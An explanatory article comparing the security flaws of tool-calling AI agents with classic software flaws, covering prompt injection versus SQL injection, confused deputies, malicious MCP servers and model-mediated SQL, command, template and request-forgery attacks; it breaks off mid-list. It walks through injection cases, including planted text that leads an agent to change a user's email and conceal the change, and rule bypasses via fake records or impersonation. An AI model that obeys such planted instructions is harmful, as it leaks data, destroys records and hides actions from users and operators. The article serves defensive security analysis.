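# How the Security Flaws of Function-Calling AI Agents Compare with Those of Ordinary Software

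## What is a function-calling agent, and where can it be attacked?

A function-calling agent is a program in which a large language model decides which of the program's functions to run, and with what arguments. The model only produces text. It writes a function's name and arguments in a structured format, and ordinary code reads this and runs the function, which might search a database, send an email or change a file. Developers also call this tool calling and use it to build coding assistants, customer-service bots and programs that operate a web browser.

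Ordinary software has done many of these jobs for decades, and its security flaws are well known. In SQL injection, an attacker types a fragment of database language into a form field, and the program runs the fragment as part of its own query. Command injection works the same way with operating system commands. A confused deputy is a program that an attacker manipulates into using privileges the attacker lacks.

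Specialists doubt that agents simply inherit the flaws and remedies of ordinary software, even though agents sit in front of the same databases and operating systems. *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (Kim, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 128 papers, calls the security challenges of agents "fundamentally different from those in traditional software systems". The US National Security Agency is more cautious. Its guidance for organisations that deploy agents, *Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2026), treats access control and input validation as still necessary but no longer enough. To judge between these views, one has to know what happens inside an agent between a request and an action.

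### The agent loop

Suppose an online shop has a support agent. Customers talk to it in a chat window, and staff use it to work through a queue of written tickets. The developers have given it four functions: `read_ticket`, `query_orders`, `fetch_url` and `send_email`. A customer writes in the chat that her order has not arrived.

The program sends the model a description of each function along with her message. In OpenAI's developer guide, *Function calling*, a description consists of a name, an explanation of when and how to use the function, and a schema, which formally lists the arguments and their types. The schema for `send_email` might ask for a recipient, a subject and a body. OpenAI's system then inserts the descriptions into the system message, the block at the start of the model's input that usually carries standing instructions. The descriptions help determine which function the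 agent runs, whereas in an ordinary software library such text is documentation for programmers and doesn't affect what the program does.

The model receives the descriptions, the developers' instructions and the customer's message as one sequence of tokens, the numbered fragments into which software cuts text for a model. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes this sequence for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Each item in the initial prompt has a role that indicates how much weight the item should have. The roles, from highest to lowest priority, are system, developer, user and assistant. The model has learned to respect these roles more or less reliably, but the labels cannot force it to do so.

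The model's output is either a message for the customer or a request for a function call. In the shop, the model would probably output a request for `query_orders`, with a database query for this customer's recent orders as the argument. The query has not run yet. OpenAI tells developers that "you must execute it and return the result", so the shop's own code reads the arguments, runs the query with the shop's database password and gets some rows back. This code is also the last point at which an ordinary program can block the query before it runs.

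The code then adds the rows to the conversation and sends everything back to the model, which outputs either another function call or an answer that ends the turn. Bolin notes that a single turn could contain hundreds of calls, and that each new prompt contains the whole previous one until the conversation grows so long that the program has to compress it. So a web page that the agent fetched at the second step is still part of the model's input at the ninth, when the model is choosing whom to email.

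OpenAI offers a "strict mode" that makes the model's calls conform to the schema. This guards against a missing argument, or a number where text belongs. It does not stop a correctly formatted call with the wrong content, such as a thief's address in place of the customer's, because both are valid strings. OpenAI also advises developers not to ask the model for an argument that their code already has. The company presents this as a way to make calls more reliable, but it probably does more for security than strict mode does. If the code supplies the order number, nobody can trick the model into supplying a different one.

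### The same jobs in a web form

The shop also has a conventional help page. A customer enters an order number, describes the problem and can paste a link to a photo of damaged goods. The server then follows a sequence of steps that a programmer wrote: it looks up the order, downloads the photo, files a ticket and sends a confirmation to the address on the customer's account.

Both programs have sinks, which are points where input can do damage. Here the sinks are the database query, the outgoing web request and the outgoing email.

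| | Web form | Support agent |
|---|---|---|
| Where outside data enters | Form fields; the file behind the link | Chat messages; tickets; fetched pages; database rows that customers once filled in |
| What sets the next step | Code written in advance | The model's output, at each pass through the loop |
| Where the database query comes from | A fixed template with a gap for the order number | The model writes all of it |
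| Where the email goes | The address on the account | Whatever address the model writes |
| Privileges | Database account, mail account, the server's network access | The same |
| Sinks | Database query, web request, email | The same |

The last two rows match. The shop gives the agent no power that the form's server lacks, and the passwords are held by the code that runs the model's calls, not by the model itself. The path from the outside data to the sink is different. Kim and colleagues make the same distinction, noting that traditional software has a workflow largely fixed in advance, while an agent can decide its workflow as it runs, depending on the task and what it reads.

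Letting the model write whole database queries is a risky design choice. The developers could have offered a function that accepts only an order number. But the riskier design is common enough to take seriously. In *Security Debt in LLM Agent Applications*, a study of recorded flaws in 50 popular agent programs, Shen, Dai and colleagues describe applications whose purpose is to turn a user's plain-language question into a database query and run it.

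A trust boundary is a line in a system where data passes from a less trusted party to a more trusted one, and where it should therefore be checked. The form has one between the customer's browser and the shop's server. The agent has that one too, plus another that is easier to overlook, which every function result crosses when it enters the model's input. The shop's own code delivers the result, but a stranger may have written the ticket or web page it contains.

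In a taint-style flaw, data that an attacker controls reaches a sink without an adequate check. SQL injection is the textbook example. If the data passes through the language model on its way to the sink, the flaw is model-mediated.

Prompt injection is text that makes a model follow an attacker's instructions. It is direct if the attacker types the text to the agent, and indirect if the text arrives in something the agent reads, such as a web page, an email, a file or the result of a function. Both kinds are possible because instructions and data reach the model in the same stream of tokens. Prompt injection on its own only changes what the model writes, but it becomes a model-mediated flaw when that output reaches a sink.

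### Tools on separate servers

In the simplest agents, the functions are part of the program's own code. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that Anthropic launched in November 2024, moves the functions into separate programs called servers. The agent application, or host, runs one client for each server, which may be on the same machine or on someone else's. The client requests a list of the server's tools, and the host gives their descriptions to the model. When the model picks a tool, the client forwards the call to the server and returns the result. Under MCP's design, a server should not see the whole conversation or look into other servers, and the host is responsible for enforcing this. Model Context Protocol (2026), the announcement of the July 2026 version, reported close to half a billion monthly downloads of the standard's main development kits.

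Suppose the shop replaces its own `send_email` with a server from a mail company. The tool's description and the code that runs now both come from outside the shop, and the description can change later. Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), the section of the standard that governs this, lets a server alter its list of tools over time. It requires clients to distrust a tool's annotations (optional notes about how the tool behaves) unless they come from a trusted server. It also recommends, but does not require, that a human be able to refuse any call. In practice, according to the NSA, a server that a user has already approved can often change what it does or what data it accesses without a new request for approval. The shop also can't count on the host to contain the damage. For instance, Bolin explains that the sandbox in Codex covers only the built-in tool for shell commands, and that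 tools from MCP servers have to enforce their own limits.

### Three attackers

**A malicious user** types into the chat window, as he might into the form, so his prompt injections are direct. Shen and colleagues assume that he has an ordinary public account, can send any input, does not know the server's internal workings and can afford the model fees for his attempts. His potential gain depends on the gap between his permissions and the agent's. If `query_orders` could return only his own orders, he would learn little by tricking the model. But the agent uses the shop's account, which can read every customer's orders, so it is a potential confused deputy.

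**Someone who plants content** doesn't have to interact with the agent directly. He can file a ticket and wait for a staff member to ask the agent for a summary, or edit a web page that the agent is likely to fetch. This is indirect prompt injection, and the person using the agent when it takes effect is innocent. Kim and colleagues regard this attacker as the most constrained of those they consider, but highly realistic. They also point out that the planted content need not contain instructions. For example, a web page might give a false address for returned goods, which the agent then passes on to a customer while following only the shop's instructions. A filter that looks for hidden commands would miss this because the page contains none.

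**Someone who supplies or tampers with a tool** controls its description, its code or both. This attacker is worth treating separately from people who plant web pages, although Kim and colleagues group them together because both act from outside the agent. A planted page matters only if the agent reads it, whereas a tool's description is in the model's input from the moment the host loads it, whatever the customer asks. The supplier's code also runs with any credentials the shop has given it. Chu (2026) observes in *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* that the agent cannot distinguish a malicious MCP server from a legitimate one.

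The NSA describes a demonstration in which researchers connected a malicious server to an agent that also had a trusted server for WhatsApp. The malicious server showed a harmless description when the user installed it, then replaced it with a hostile one after its second use. The agent then leaked the user's WhatsApp messages. The attack worked even though the malicious server had no access to WhatsApp, because the agent had access through the trusted server.

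Kim and colleagues also describe an attacker with direct access to the agent's internals, who can poison its model or stored memory. They consider this attacker the most dangerous and the least practical.

### Three tests of transfer

People now record flaws in agents in the same system as other software flaws. CVE is the public catalogue of individual vulnerabilities. For example, CVE-2025-49596 is a flaw in MCP Inspector, a program for testing MCP servers, that let an attacker run code remotely by sending a crafted message. CWE is the catalogue of weakness types, such as operating-system command injection (CWE-78) and code injection (CWE-94). CVSS is a severity score from 0 to 10. Among the vulnerabilities Shen and colleagues collected, code injections averaged 9.24, and open redirects, which send a visitor to an untrusted site, averaged 4.30. They also found one code injection, CVE-2024-23752,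 misfiled under missing authorization, and some records with no weakness type.

Even when an agent's flaw is labelled correctly, whether it counts as an old flaw depends on what one is comparing. Chu lists a malicious MCP server among the threats with "no direct analogues in classical LLM safety or traditional software security". That seems too strong, because programmers have long had to worry about malicious libraries, which also steal data from whoever installs them. The difference is that a malicious MCP server can carry its attack in a plain-English description, with nothing wrong in the code. Another of Chu's examples is a document that corrupts an agent's memory and takes effect weeks later. This resembles stored cross-site scripting, where an attacker leaves a script in a website comment and it runs in the browser of whoever opens the page next.

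We can compare an agent's flaw with the classic flaw in ordinary software on three points: whether the same kind of mistake in the design or code causes it, whether it gives the attacker the same data or control, and whether the same remedy works as completely. An attack class can be the same in agents and ordinary software on one point and differ on another.

Suppose an attacker plants a ticket that leads the agent to email him another customer's home address. This is an ordinary data leak, and the web form could suffer one too, but only if a programmer had made a mistake, such as letting visitors set the recipient or look up other people's orders. The agent can leak the address even when all four of its functions work as intended.

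The fix for the form only partly protects the agent. On the form, the programmer would restrict the recipient to the address on the customer's account, and the shop can apply the same rule to `send_email`. But the attacker filed the ticket, so the address on the account is his. The form would still be safe because its confirmation email follows a template. The model writes the agent's email, so that email could include the other customer's address unless the shop also stops `query_orders` from reading anyone else's orders while the agent handles that ticket.

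## Is prompt injection the same kind of flaw as SQL injection?

Prompt injection is named after SQL injection, which has a very effective remedy. Whether the two are the same kind of flaw matters because a developer who thinks they are will look for a similar remedy for prompt injection.

### How a value becomes part of a query

The shop's help page looks up orders by number. A careless programmer might build the database query by joining a fixed piece of text to whatever the customer typed:

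`"SELECT status FROM orders WHERE number = " + input`

The database receives a single string and parses it into a tree that represents its grammatical structure before running it. A customer who types 1042 adds one leaf to that tree. An attacker can type 1042, then OR, then a comparison that is always true. This adds a new branch to the tree and makes the condition hold for every order in the table. The square brackets below mark what each visitor typed.

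```
Customer                     Attacker

condition                    condition
└─ number = [1042]           └─ OR
                                ├─ number = [1042
                                └─ a comparison that is always true]
```

Filtering out suspicious characters often fails. In *The Essence of Command Injection Attacks in Web Applications* (2006), Su and Wassermann give the example of an online store that neutralises every quotation mark in its input so that nobody can end quoted text early. But the store identifies card types by number, and numbers don't need quotation marks, so an attacker could list every customer's card number without typing a quotation mark.

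A parameterised query prevents SQL injection by fixing the query's structure before the database receives the customer's text. The program first sends `SELECT status FROM orders WHERE number = ?`, which the database parses into a tree. The program then supplies the customer's text, and the database binds it to the leaf where the question mark stands. An attacker's text cannot add a branch, so the database treats an injection attempt as an odd value that matches no order. The page still needs a permission check because a visitor can type someone else's order number.

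### A formal test for injection

Su and Wassermann also gave the first formal definition of this kind of attack. They treat a web application as a function P that joins constant strings, which the programmer wrote, to inputs i₁ to iₙ, each of which may pass through a filter f. The result is a query q = P(i₁, …, iₙ). It is an attack if it meets two conditions:

- q has a valid parse tree, so the database would actually run it.
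- At least one filtered input fₖ(iₖ) in q is not a "valid syntactic form". To be valid, an input must have a node in the tree that covers all of it and nothing else, and the node must be of a kind that the programmer permits.

A single number node covers the customer's 1042, so it passes, whereas the attacker's text runs from one comparison into another and fails.

Su and Wassermann implemented the definition in a program called SQLCHECK, which puts markers around each input and tracks them into the finished query. It then parses the query with a grammar that allows markers only around whole nodes of the parse tree. In tests on real web applications with real attacks, SQLCHECK blocked every attack and allowed every legitimate input, taking about 3 milliseconds per query.

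In *Defining Code-injection Attacks* (2012), Ray and Ligatti pointed out that this definition misses some attacks and flags some harmless input. A call to a database function can occupy a single node, so an attacker could insert one and pass the test. Su and Wassermann let programmers forbid function calls, but Ray and Ligatti doubted that programmers would know exactly what to forbid. If a program joins a file name and a file extension from two separate inputs, neither input fills a whole node, so the test flags both even though they are harmless. Ray and Ligatti proposed that input counts as code if any of it ends up outside a finished value, such as a number or a piece of quoted text.

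So even for SQL injection, specialists took years to define the flaw precisely. But both definitions make it possible to determine whether a query contains an injection before it runs, using only the query, the grammar of the language and a record of which characters came from outside.

### Why a prompt has no such test

As in the careless query, the support agent's program joins trusted and untrusted text, here in the single sequence of tokens that the model receives. The model uses the whole sequence to calculate how likely each possible next token is, with no parser to build a tree from it.

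Suppose a ticket contains the sentence "Please send the replacement to my office instead." This is both data about what a customer wants and a request that a good support agent might act on. The developers can put the ticket inside tags and tell the model to treat the contents as data. That may make an attack less likely to succeed, but the tags are tokens like the rest of the input and can't force the model to follow that instruction.

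Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues (2025), in *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing*, argue that agents are useful partly because they pick up new instructions as they work. For example, an agent asked to summarise a software issue might find that the issue depends on another and decide to summarise both. Whether such a change is welcome depends on who wrote the text that prompted it and how much the task changes.

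Ordinary software occasionally has this problem too. Su and Wassermann mention the bug tracker Bugzilla, which stores users' query conditions and runs them later. Under their definition, the programmer can permit additional kinds of node to allow for this. The shop can't do the same for tickets, because there is no grammar of acceptable requests to choose from.

Researchers instead tend to define prompt injection by its result. In the definition that Damianakis and Psounis (2026), in *SoK*, use, a model's input consists of the developer's prompt s, the user's message u and outside data d. The attacker inserts text x into u or d, and the model produces a response R. A judge then decides whether R achieves the attacker's objective O in violation of the developer's policy or the user's intent. The attacker looks for the x that maximises

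Pr[JUDGE(R, O) = True].

The probability is needed because the same text can succeed on one run and fail on the next. The judge also needs the model's response, whereas SQLCHECK can examine a query before it runs. A developer couldn't test every possible attack in advance either. Damianakis and Psounis calculate that a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows about 10²⁵⁰ sequences of only 50 tokens.

The formal test also fails on the database query that the support agent's model writes. The query has a parse tree, but applying the test depends on knowing which parts came from outside, and the programmer wrote none of it. If the model is treated as an elaborate filter, the whole query counts as input. A single node at the top of the tree then covers everything, so the test must either permit all queries or forbid all of them. If the developers instead offer the model a function that accepts only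 an order number, the programmer again writes the query, and the test works as before.

### The NCSC's "inherently confusable" deputy

The best-known case against the analogy is David C's *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, published in December 2025 by the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the government body that advises on computer security. His impression from talking to colleagues is that many web security specialists assume the two flaws are conceptually similar. He considers this mistake dangerous because it leads people to expect a complete fix.

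He argues that the systems where the classic flaws occur handle data and instructions differently. A database, for example, carries out instructions and stores data, and a parameterised query prevents injection by enforcing this difference. A language model has no such difference to enforce, because "there is only ever 'next token'". He regards detecting attacks, marking data as data, and training models to prefer the developer's instructions as attempts to overlay a distinction that the technology lacks. He concludes that prompt injection may never have a complete remedy, though this is a judgement about current models and doesn't prove that all possible models would have the flaw.

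David C suggests thinking of the model as a confused deputy instead. The term comes from a 1988 paper by Norm Hardy about a compiler on a shared computer. The compiler had permission to write to a system directory, where it kept statistics about its use. It also let users name a file for debugging output. A user gave it the name of the system's billing file, which was in the same directory, and the compiler overwrote the billing records. The user had no permission to change that file, but the operating system checked only the compiler's permissions.

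Hardy's remedy was the capability, a reference to a file that also carries permission to use it. A user who wants debugging output has to give the compiler a capability for the output file. He can't name the billing file as the output file because he has no capability for it. The compiler uses its own capability to write the statistics and the user's capability to write the debugging output, so it never has to determine whose permission applies.

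When a customer tries to trick the agent directly, the shop can apply the same idea by running `query_orders` with that customer's permissions. The idea is harder to apply when a staff member asks for a summary of a stranger's ticket, because the model reads text from both people and nothing in its next request for a function call reliably shows whose instructions it is following. This is why David C calls a language model "inherently confusable".

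David C tells designers to assume that an attacker can use any tool the model can call, and to put limits in ordinary code. He also recommends a rule from an exchange between the programmer Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista. When a model processes information from someone, its privileges should drop to that person's level. An agent that read a stranger's ticket would then lose access to other customers' orders. This would be safe, but a staff member who wanted help with fifty tickets at once might find the agent nearly useless. David C says that if a system can't tolerate the remaining risk, it may not be a good use for a language model.

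David C slightly overstates the contrast with Hardy's compiler. Capabilities took away the power of a dishonest file name without making the compiler any better at recognising one. The deputy in an agent is the whole program, not only the model, and the code that runs the function calls can check permissions as strictly as Hardy's operating system. The same remedy therefore works wherever that code knows whose permissions should apply, even though the model remains as easy to fool.

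### The case for the analogy

Willison named prompt injection in September 2022 by analogy with SQL injection. Early applications pasted a user's text directly after the developer's instructions, just as careless programmers had pasted form fields into queries. *Shifting from Injection to Interaction* (Singh, Abuadbba and colleagues, 2026) describes HouYi, a prompt injection attack inspired by SQL injection. It combines text that fits the application's normal use, a separator meant to make the model treat the earlier instructions as finished, and the attacker's own request. The separator serves the same purpose as the quotation mark an SQL attacker uses to end quoted text early. Unlike the quotation mark, it doesn't always work, because the model may not treat the earlier instructions as finished.

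MITRE's official catalogue of weakness types also supports the comparison. *CWE-1427*, added in November 2024, covers programs that build prompts from outside data such that the model fails to distinguish users' input from developers' instructions. MITRE classifies it as a kind of command injection (CWE-77).

One of MITRE's examples is a chatbot that explains the difference between two entries in the catalogue. An attacker types an entry's number and adds an unrelated request. MITRE suggests accepting only inputs that consist of "CWE-" followed by digits. This is a good fix, and the shop could do the same with order numbers, but it works because valid inputs have a rigid format, which support tickets lack. MITRE still rates cleaning user input as highly effective in general. David C warns against relying on filters for known bad phrases, since attackers can reword them indefinitely. He is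 surely right about free text, and MITRE's rating is a good example of the false confidence that worries him.

In its notes on how to use the entry, however, MITRE warns that the root cause may be a different weakness if a program builds prompts from third-party sources that it should not have trusted, as can happen in indirect prompt injection. MITRE's classification of prompt injection as a type of command injection is therefore best supported for direct prompt injection.

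Singh and colleagues look for classic software weaknesses that match each of the ten main risks for language-model applications on the 2025 list from OWASP, a non-profit organisation for software security. They compare them on four criteria: how the attacker's influence enters, how the system processes it, which security boundary it violates and what happens as a result. They match prompt injection to cross-site scripting (CWE-79), SQL injection (CWE-89), code injection (CWE-94) and command injection (CWE-77), as well as CWE-1427. They match "excessive agency", or giving a model too much power to act, to missing authorization and missing authentication. They found no equivalent for misinformation.

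The researchers made these matches using their own judgement, then used them to sort 105 earlier studies. They conclude that prompt injection closely mirrors the classic injection flaws in structure, but note that an interpreter executes SQL according to its syntax, while a model interprets natural language. This difference falls under their second criterion, which should probably count for more than the other three when a developer chooses a remedy, because parameterised queries work by changing how the database processes the input.

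In the new edition of its list, published in August, OWASP (2026) keeps prompt injection in first place and says it has expanded the mappings to CWE, a catalogue of software weaknesses. Its advice, however, is close to the NCSC's. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*, OWASP tells developers to assume that attackers will eventually get past the model's instruction boundary, and to limit what the model may do and where its outputs can go. Excessive agency has risen from sixth place to third. SC Media's *OWASP updates top 10 security risks for LLM applications* lists "improper output handling", which covers programs that pass on a model's text without checking it, in last place, down from fifth in 2025. It is arguably the risk on the list that most resembles SQL injection.

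### Memory protection was incomplete too

David C's argument depends on the idea that the classic remedies solved the confusion between data and instructions at its root. This is a fair description of parameterised queries, but the history of memory protection is less clear-cut.

In a buffer overflow, a program copies input into a region of memory too small for it. The excess overwrites neighbouring memory, which may include the address of the code the program should run next. In the original form of the attack, the input contained machine instructions, and the attacker changed the address to point to them. Processor makers responded with the no-execute bit, which marks a region of memory as data. The processor then will not run anything stored there.

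Christodorescu and colleagues use the no-execute bit as an example of the firm guarantee that agents lack. They ask readers to imagine building memory protection on a no-execute bit that works only with some probability. If a check stops unauthorised access 99% of the time, attackers can search for inputs that fall into the remaining 1%.

But the no-execute bit did not stop attackers from taking over programs. They overwrote the address so that it pointed to code already in the program or its libraries, instead of supplying their own instructions. In 2007 the computer scientist Hovav Shacham showed that attackers could perform almost any computation by stringing together short fragments of existing code, a technique called return-oriented programming. The no-execute bit worked as designed during these attacks, since the processor never ran data as code.

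This is a lot like what happens to the support agent. A planted ticket leads the agent to call the shop's own functions, in an order and with arguments that suit the attacker. Because the ticket adds no code to the shop's system, perfectly separating data from code in the shop's software would not prevent this.

David C also cites Arm's Memory Tagging Extension as a remedy that enforces the separation, but it actually checks whether a pointer and the memory it reaches have the same tag. With only 16 tags, a wrong pointer can match by chance, so ordinary software also relies on some defences that work only most of the time. Still, the no-execute bit reliably removed one whole method of attack and forced attackers to find a harder one, whereas marking a ticket as data does not reliably rule out any method of prompt injection.

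Christodorescu and colleagues think a closer parallel is dynamic code loading, in which a running program loads new code, as a browser does with the scripts on a web page. Browsers have never made this completely safe, but they restrict which scripts may load and what data each script can read, and they check whether a script has changed since the developer approved it. These protections depend on knowing where each script came from. An agent usually can't trace an instruction to its source as reliably once the instruction is in the model's input.

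### Comparing cause, effect and remedy

MITRE and Singh and colleagues are right that both flaws arise when a program mixes untrusted text with trusted instructions. But the NCSC has the better argument about the cause. Mixing them in a SQL query is a mistake that a careful programmer can avoid, while the support agent has to read tickets to do its job, so no programmer can keep untrusted text away from the model.

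The analogy holds better for the flaws' effects. A tricked agent with access to `query_orders` can expose the same rows as an SQL injection. MITRE records an example in which a library used a model to write database queries, and prompt injection let an attacker run arbitrary Python code. MITRE describes this as a chain, with prompt injection leading to ordinary code injection. The two flaws differ in how far the damage can spread. SQL injection usually begins with the privileges of one database account, while prompt injection gives the attacker a way to reach all of the agent's functions, though the model may not do what the attacker wants.

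The remedy depends on which part of the agent needs protection. The shop could replace `query_orders` with a function that accepts an order number, binds it as a parameter in a fixed query and takes the customer's identity from the login. No prompt injection could then change the structure of that query or use it to read another customer's order. But an attacker could still plant text that leads the agent to tell a customer her refund has gone through when it hasn't.

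## Which classic flaws can be reached through an agent's tools?

Many developers give their agents functions much broader than an order lookup, letting the model write a whole database query, shell command or web address. An attacker who can influence that text may reach flaws that programmers have known about for decades.

In these model-mediated flaws, the model turns the attacker's text into an argument for a tool, and the tool passes the argument to a sink unchecked. For example, a planted ticket might lead the shop's agent to call `fetch_url` with the address of a server inside the shop's network. The function will fetch that address unless its code checks where it leads.

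Researchers haven't settled on a name for reaching a classic flaw through an agent's tools. Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian (2026), in *From Prompt Injection to Web Exploitation*, call it an LLM-mediated web attack. *Towards Demystifying and Repairing LLM-in-the-Loop Vulnerabilities* (2026) uses the term "LLM-in-the-loop vulnerabilities" and presents a dataset of 116 such flaws and others from the wider ecosystem of language-model software.

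### A plain-English request that deletes a table

LlamaIndex is an open-source library that connects language models to documents and databases. Its text-to-SQL feature lets people query a database in plain language. *CVE-2024-23751* (2024), an entry in the US National Vulnerability Database, reports a flaw in this feature that affects five of the library's components in versions up to 0.9.34. In the entry's example, an attacker deletes a year's student records by typing "Drop the Students table".

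Suppose a school puts a question box for its database on a public page. The attack would go like this:

1. The attacker types the sentence into the box, and the school's application passes it to LlamaIndex.
2. LlamaIndex puts the sentence into a prompt with a description of the database's tables, and asks the model for a matching SQL query.
3. The model writes a valid SQL statement that deletes the table, because the sentence asks for that.
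4. LlamaIndex sends the statement to the database, which deletes the table if the application's account has permission to do so.

Here the model translates the request accurately, and the database runs a well-formed statement from a trusted account. The mistake was letting untrusted input determine what that account does.

A filter that looks for SQL in the user's input finds none, because the attacker sends an English sentence and the model writes the SQL after the filter has run. A crude filter might flag the words "drop" and "table", but the attacker could instead ask the school to get rid of this year's student records. According to the security company SentinelOne's entry on the flaw, it bypasses traditional defences because the input is natural language.

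A filter between the model and the database could at least reject any SQL statement that deletes a table. But, as with the support agent's queries, it couldn't identify which parts of the SQL came from outside.

The flaw's official ratings are much like those of any other SQL injection. OSV's *CVE-2024-23751* (2024), an entry in a database of open-source flaws, gives it a CVSS score of 9.8. That score is based on the assumption that an attack is easy, needs no account and seriously damages the secrecy, integrity and availability of data. The US cybersecurity agency CISA, whose assessment GCVE (2024) reproduces, also considers the attack automatable but rates its technical impact as only partial. The actual damage depends mostly on the database account's permissions. If the school had given LlamaIndex a read-only account, the table would have survived, but the attacker could still have asked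 for everyone's grades.

LlamaIndex couldn't easily patch this flaw, because the feature exists to run SQL that a model has written. GitHub Advisory Database's *SQL injection in llama-index* (2024) listed no patched version when it was last updated, a week after the flaw became public. LlamaIndex's *Text-to-SQL Guide (Query Engine + Retriever)* warns that running arbitrary SQL "can be a security risk" and recommends restricted accounts, read-only databases and sandboxing, which leaves the remedy to application developers.

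### How reliably prompt-to-SQL injection works

Pedro, Carreira and colleagues (2023) were the first to systematically study this kind of attack, in *From Prompt Injections to SQL Injection Attacks*. They built a small job-posting website with a chatbot that used GPT-3.5 and LangChain, another library for connecting models to tools. The chatbot's account could read and change everything in the database. They tested a "chain", which runs one query for each question, and an "agent", which can run several, and repeated each attack 30 times.

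With LangChain's standard prompt, an attacker could delete a table, change someone's phone number or list every user's details just by asking. All three attacks succeeded in every run on both versions.

The researchers then added a rule to the prompt that the model must never modify data. The model refused a simple request to ignore this rule and delete a table, but it complied every time when the attacker's message also contained a fake record of the same deletion succeeding. Another rule limited the model to returning the current user's data. Attackers got around it in every run by claiming to be the user whose data they wanted.

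Attackers could also plant text in a job posting and wait for someone else to ask about jobs. One posting contained a claim that there were no jobs, which the chain repeated to the user in every run and the agent in 60% of runs. Another contained instructions to replace a user's email address with the attacker's, which would allow an account takeover, and then answer the original question without mentioning the change. This attack succeeded against the agent in every run. The chain was safe only because the attack takes more than one query.

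Five of the seven models could run both versions reliably. The attacks that broke the added rules worked on all five, as did the false claim about jobs. GPT-4 was the hardest to manipulate. Attacks on it needed more complicated text, and the researchers couldn't reproduce the account takeover. PaLM 2 and Llama 2 did change the email address, but then revealed the attack in their answers or got stuck repeating the change. Pedro and colleagues attribute this to the models' trouble with complicated instructions, so a failed attack doesn't always mean that the model detected it.

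These models are now several generations old. In 2026, Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian tried similar techniques on newer models without success. They found that simply telling a model to ignore its previous instructions no longer worked reliably, although they didn't try to find better wording.

Pedro and colleagues also tested four defences on a bookshop application, which together stopped all seven attacks. A read-only database account blocked every attack that changed the database. To protect other users' data, the researchers wrote a program that altered each query to read only the current user's rows, which took about 2 milliseconds per query. Both defences are ordinary code, so an attacker gains nothing by rewording his request. Loading the user's own data into the prompt beforehand also prevented leaks, but would be expensive with a lot of data.

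None of these three defences stopped the false claim about jobs, because the chatbot only had to read the posting and treat it as true. To counter it, the researchers used a second model to inspect query results for planted instructions. This check added about 0.4 seconds to each answer, and they acknowledge that an attacker might fool the second model too.

### Commands, templates and generated code

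Command injection changes less when a model is involved. Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian describe CVE-2025-5277, a flaw that the security firm Snyk reported in an MCP server for controlling Amazon's cloud services. One of the server's tools ran commands in a way that let an attacker append their own, a mistake any experienced programmer would recognise.

But this server usually runs on a developer's own machine, where an outsider can't connect to it. An attacker can reach it through the model instead, by hiding an instruction in a file in a code repository. After the developer opens that file in a coding assistant and asks for a list of her storage folders, the assistant calls the tool with the attacker's command attached. The model lets more people exploit the flaw, but the fix is still to stop the server from treating an argument as part of a command line.

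Sun, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *VIPER-MCP*, searched for such mistakes in the source code of 39,884 open-source MCP server repositories. Their system traces how a tool's arguments could reach a shell command, a web request or a file operation. It then writes plain-language prompts to test whether an agent can be led to call the tool with a harmful argument. The researchers found and exploited 106 previously unknown flaws, 67 of which had CVE numbers when the paper was written.

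One such flaw was in bytebot, an agent that operates a desktop computer. Its tool for writing files inserted the file's path into a shell command that ran with administrator rights. A crafted path could therefore give an attacker full control inside the container where bytebot ran. A user could not have spotted the flaw from the tool's description, because the tool did write files.

The 106 flaws don't show how common such mistakes are, because the system looks for only three types of flaw and counts one only after exploiting it.

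Template injection follows the same pattern. A template engine fills the gaps in a page or message, and many engines also evaluate small expressions in the template. If a program uses outside text as the template itself, an attacker can supply expressions that run code on the server. Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian take their example from the 2025 paper by Fengyu Liu and colleagues that introduced AgentFuzz, an automatic detector of taint-style flaws in agents. An application passed the model's entire response to the template engine Jinja2 as a template, so the attacker only had to get the model to repeat some template code. The code reaches the engine through the model, but the programmer could prevent the attack in the usual way, by writing a fixed template and inserting the response as a value.

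Some programs are built to run code that a model has written, often to solve a calculation or analyse a spreadsheet. In *Demystifying RCE Vulnerabilities in LLM-Integrated Apps*, Liu, Deng and colleagues (2023) looked for remote code execution (RCE) flaws in 11 frameworks for building applications on language models. Their tool, LLMSmith, traces call paths backwards from functions that execute code to the functions that application developers call. It found 51 such paths in about 20 seconds. The researchers checked them by hand and found that 44 could let an attacker run arbitrary code.

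The researchers found 20 vulnerabilities, of which 19 allowed remote code execution and one let an attacker read and write arbitrary files. Thirteen received CVE numbers. The researchers found no vulnerability in Auto-GPT, one of the frameworks, which also ran generated code but in a container isolated from the host.

Liu and colleagues then tested 51 public applications that might be affected. They exploited 17 of them, 16 through remote code execution and one through SQL injection.

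### Web pages and other people's records

Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian report that Johann Rehberger, a security researcher, demonstrated cross-site scripting on DeepSeek's chat site in 2024. He included an encoded script in his prompt and asked the model to decode it. The site displayed the answer as live page content, so the browser ran the script, which could read the token that identified the logged-in user.

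A filter that looked for scripts in the prompt would have found only a string of letters and numbers, because the model decoded the string later. The site's own mistake was still the traditional one, and the remedy is also the traditional one of converting a response into harmless text before the browser displays it.

An attacker can often access another user's records without injection. In another of Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian's examples, a company's public chatbot looked up orders without checking who was asking, and the order numbers followed a predictable pattern. Sumit Shah, who reported the flaw in 2025, could ask for the email address on someone else's order, then for delivery addresses on several orders at once. A web form without an ownership check would leak the same data, and the company could fix either one by adding that check. The model mainly makes the attack easier, because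 the attacker can describe what he wants without knowing the request format of the company's internal system.

### One request-forgery flaw, seven models

In server-side request forgery, an attacker uses a server as a confused deputy, getting it to fetch an address that he can't reach himself. Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian built a deliberately vulnerable concert website called TicketOracle to see how much the choice of model affects this attack. The site's assistant had one tool, which fetched any address the model supplied. An administrative service on the same machine accepted requests only from that machine, so the assistant could reach it but outsiders couldn't.

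They tried five scenarios:

- **Port probing:** the attacker asks the assistant to contact an internal port, to learn whether a service is running there.
- **Data leak:** he asks it to fetch an administrative page with users' personal details.
- **State change:** he asks it to fetch an address that deletes a user or an event, and the server confirms the deletion.
- **Blind request:** he asks for the same kind of change, but the server's response is empty. The researchers used the server's log to see whether the request had arrived.
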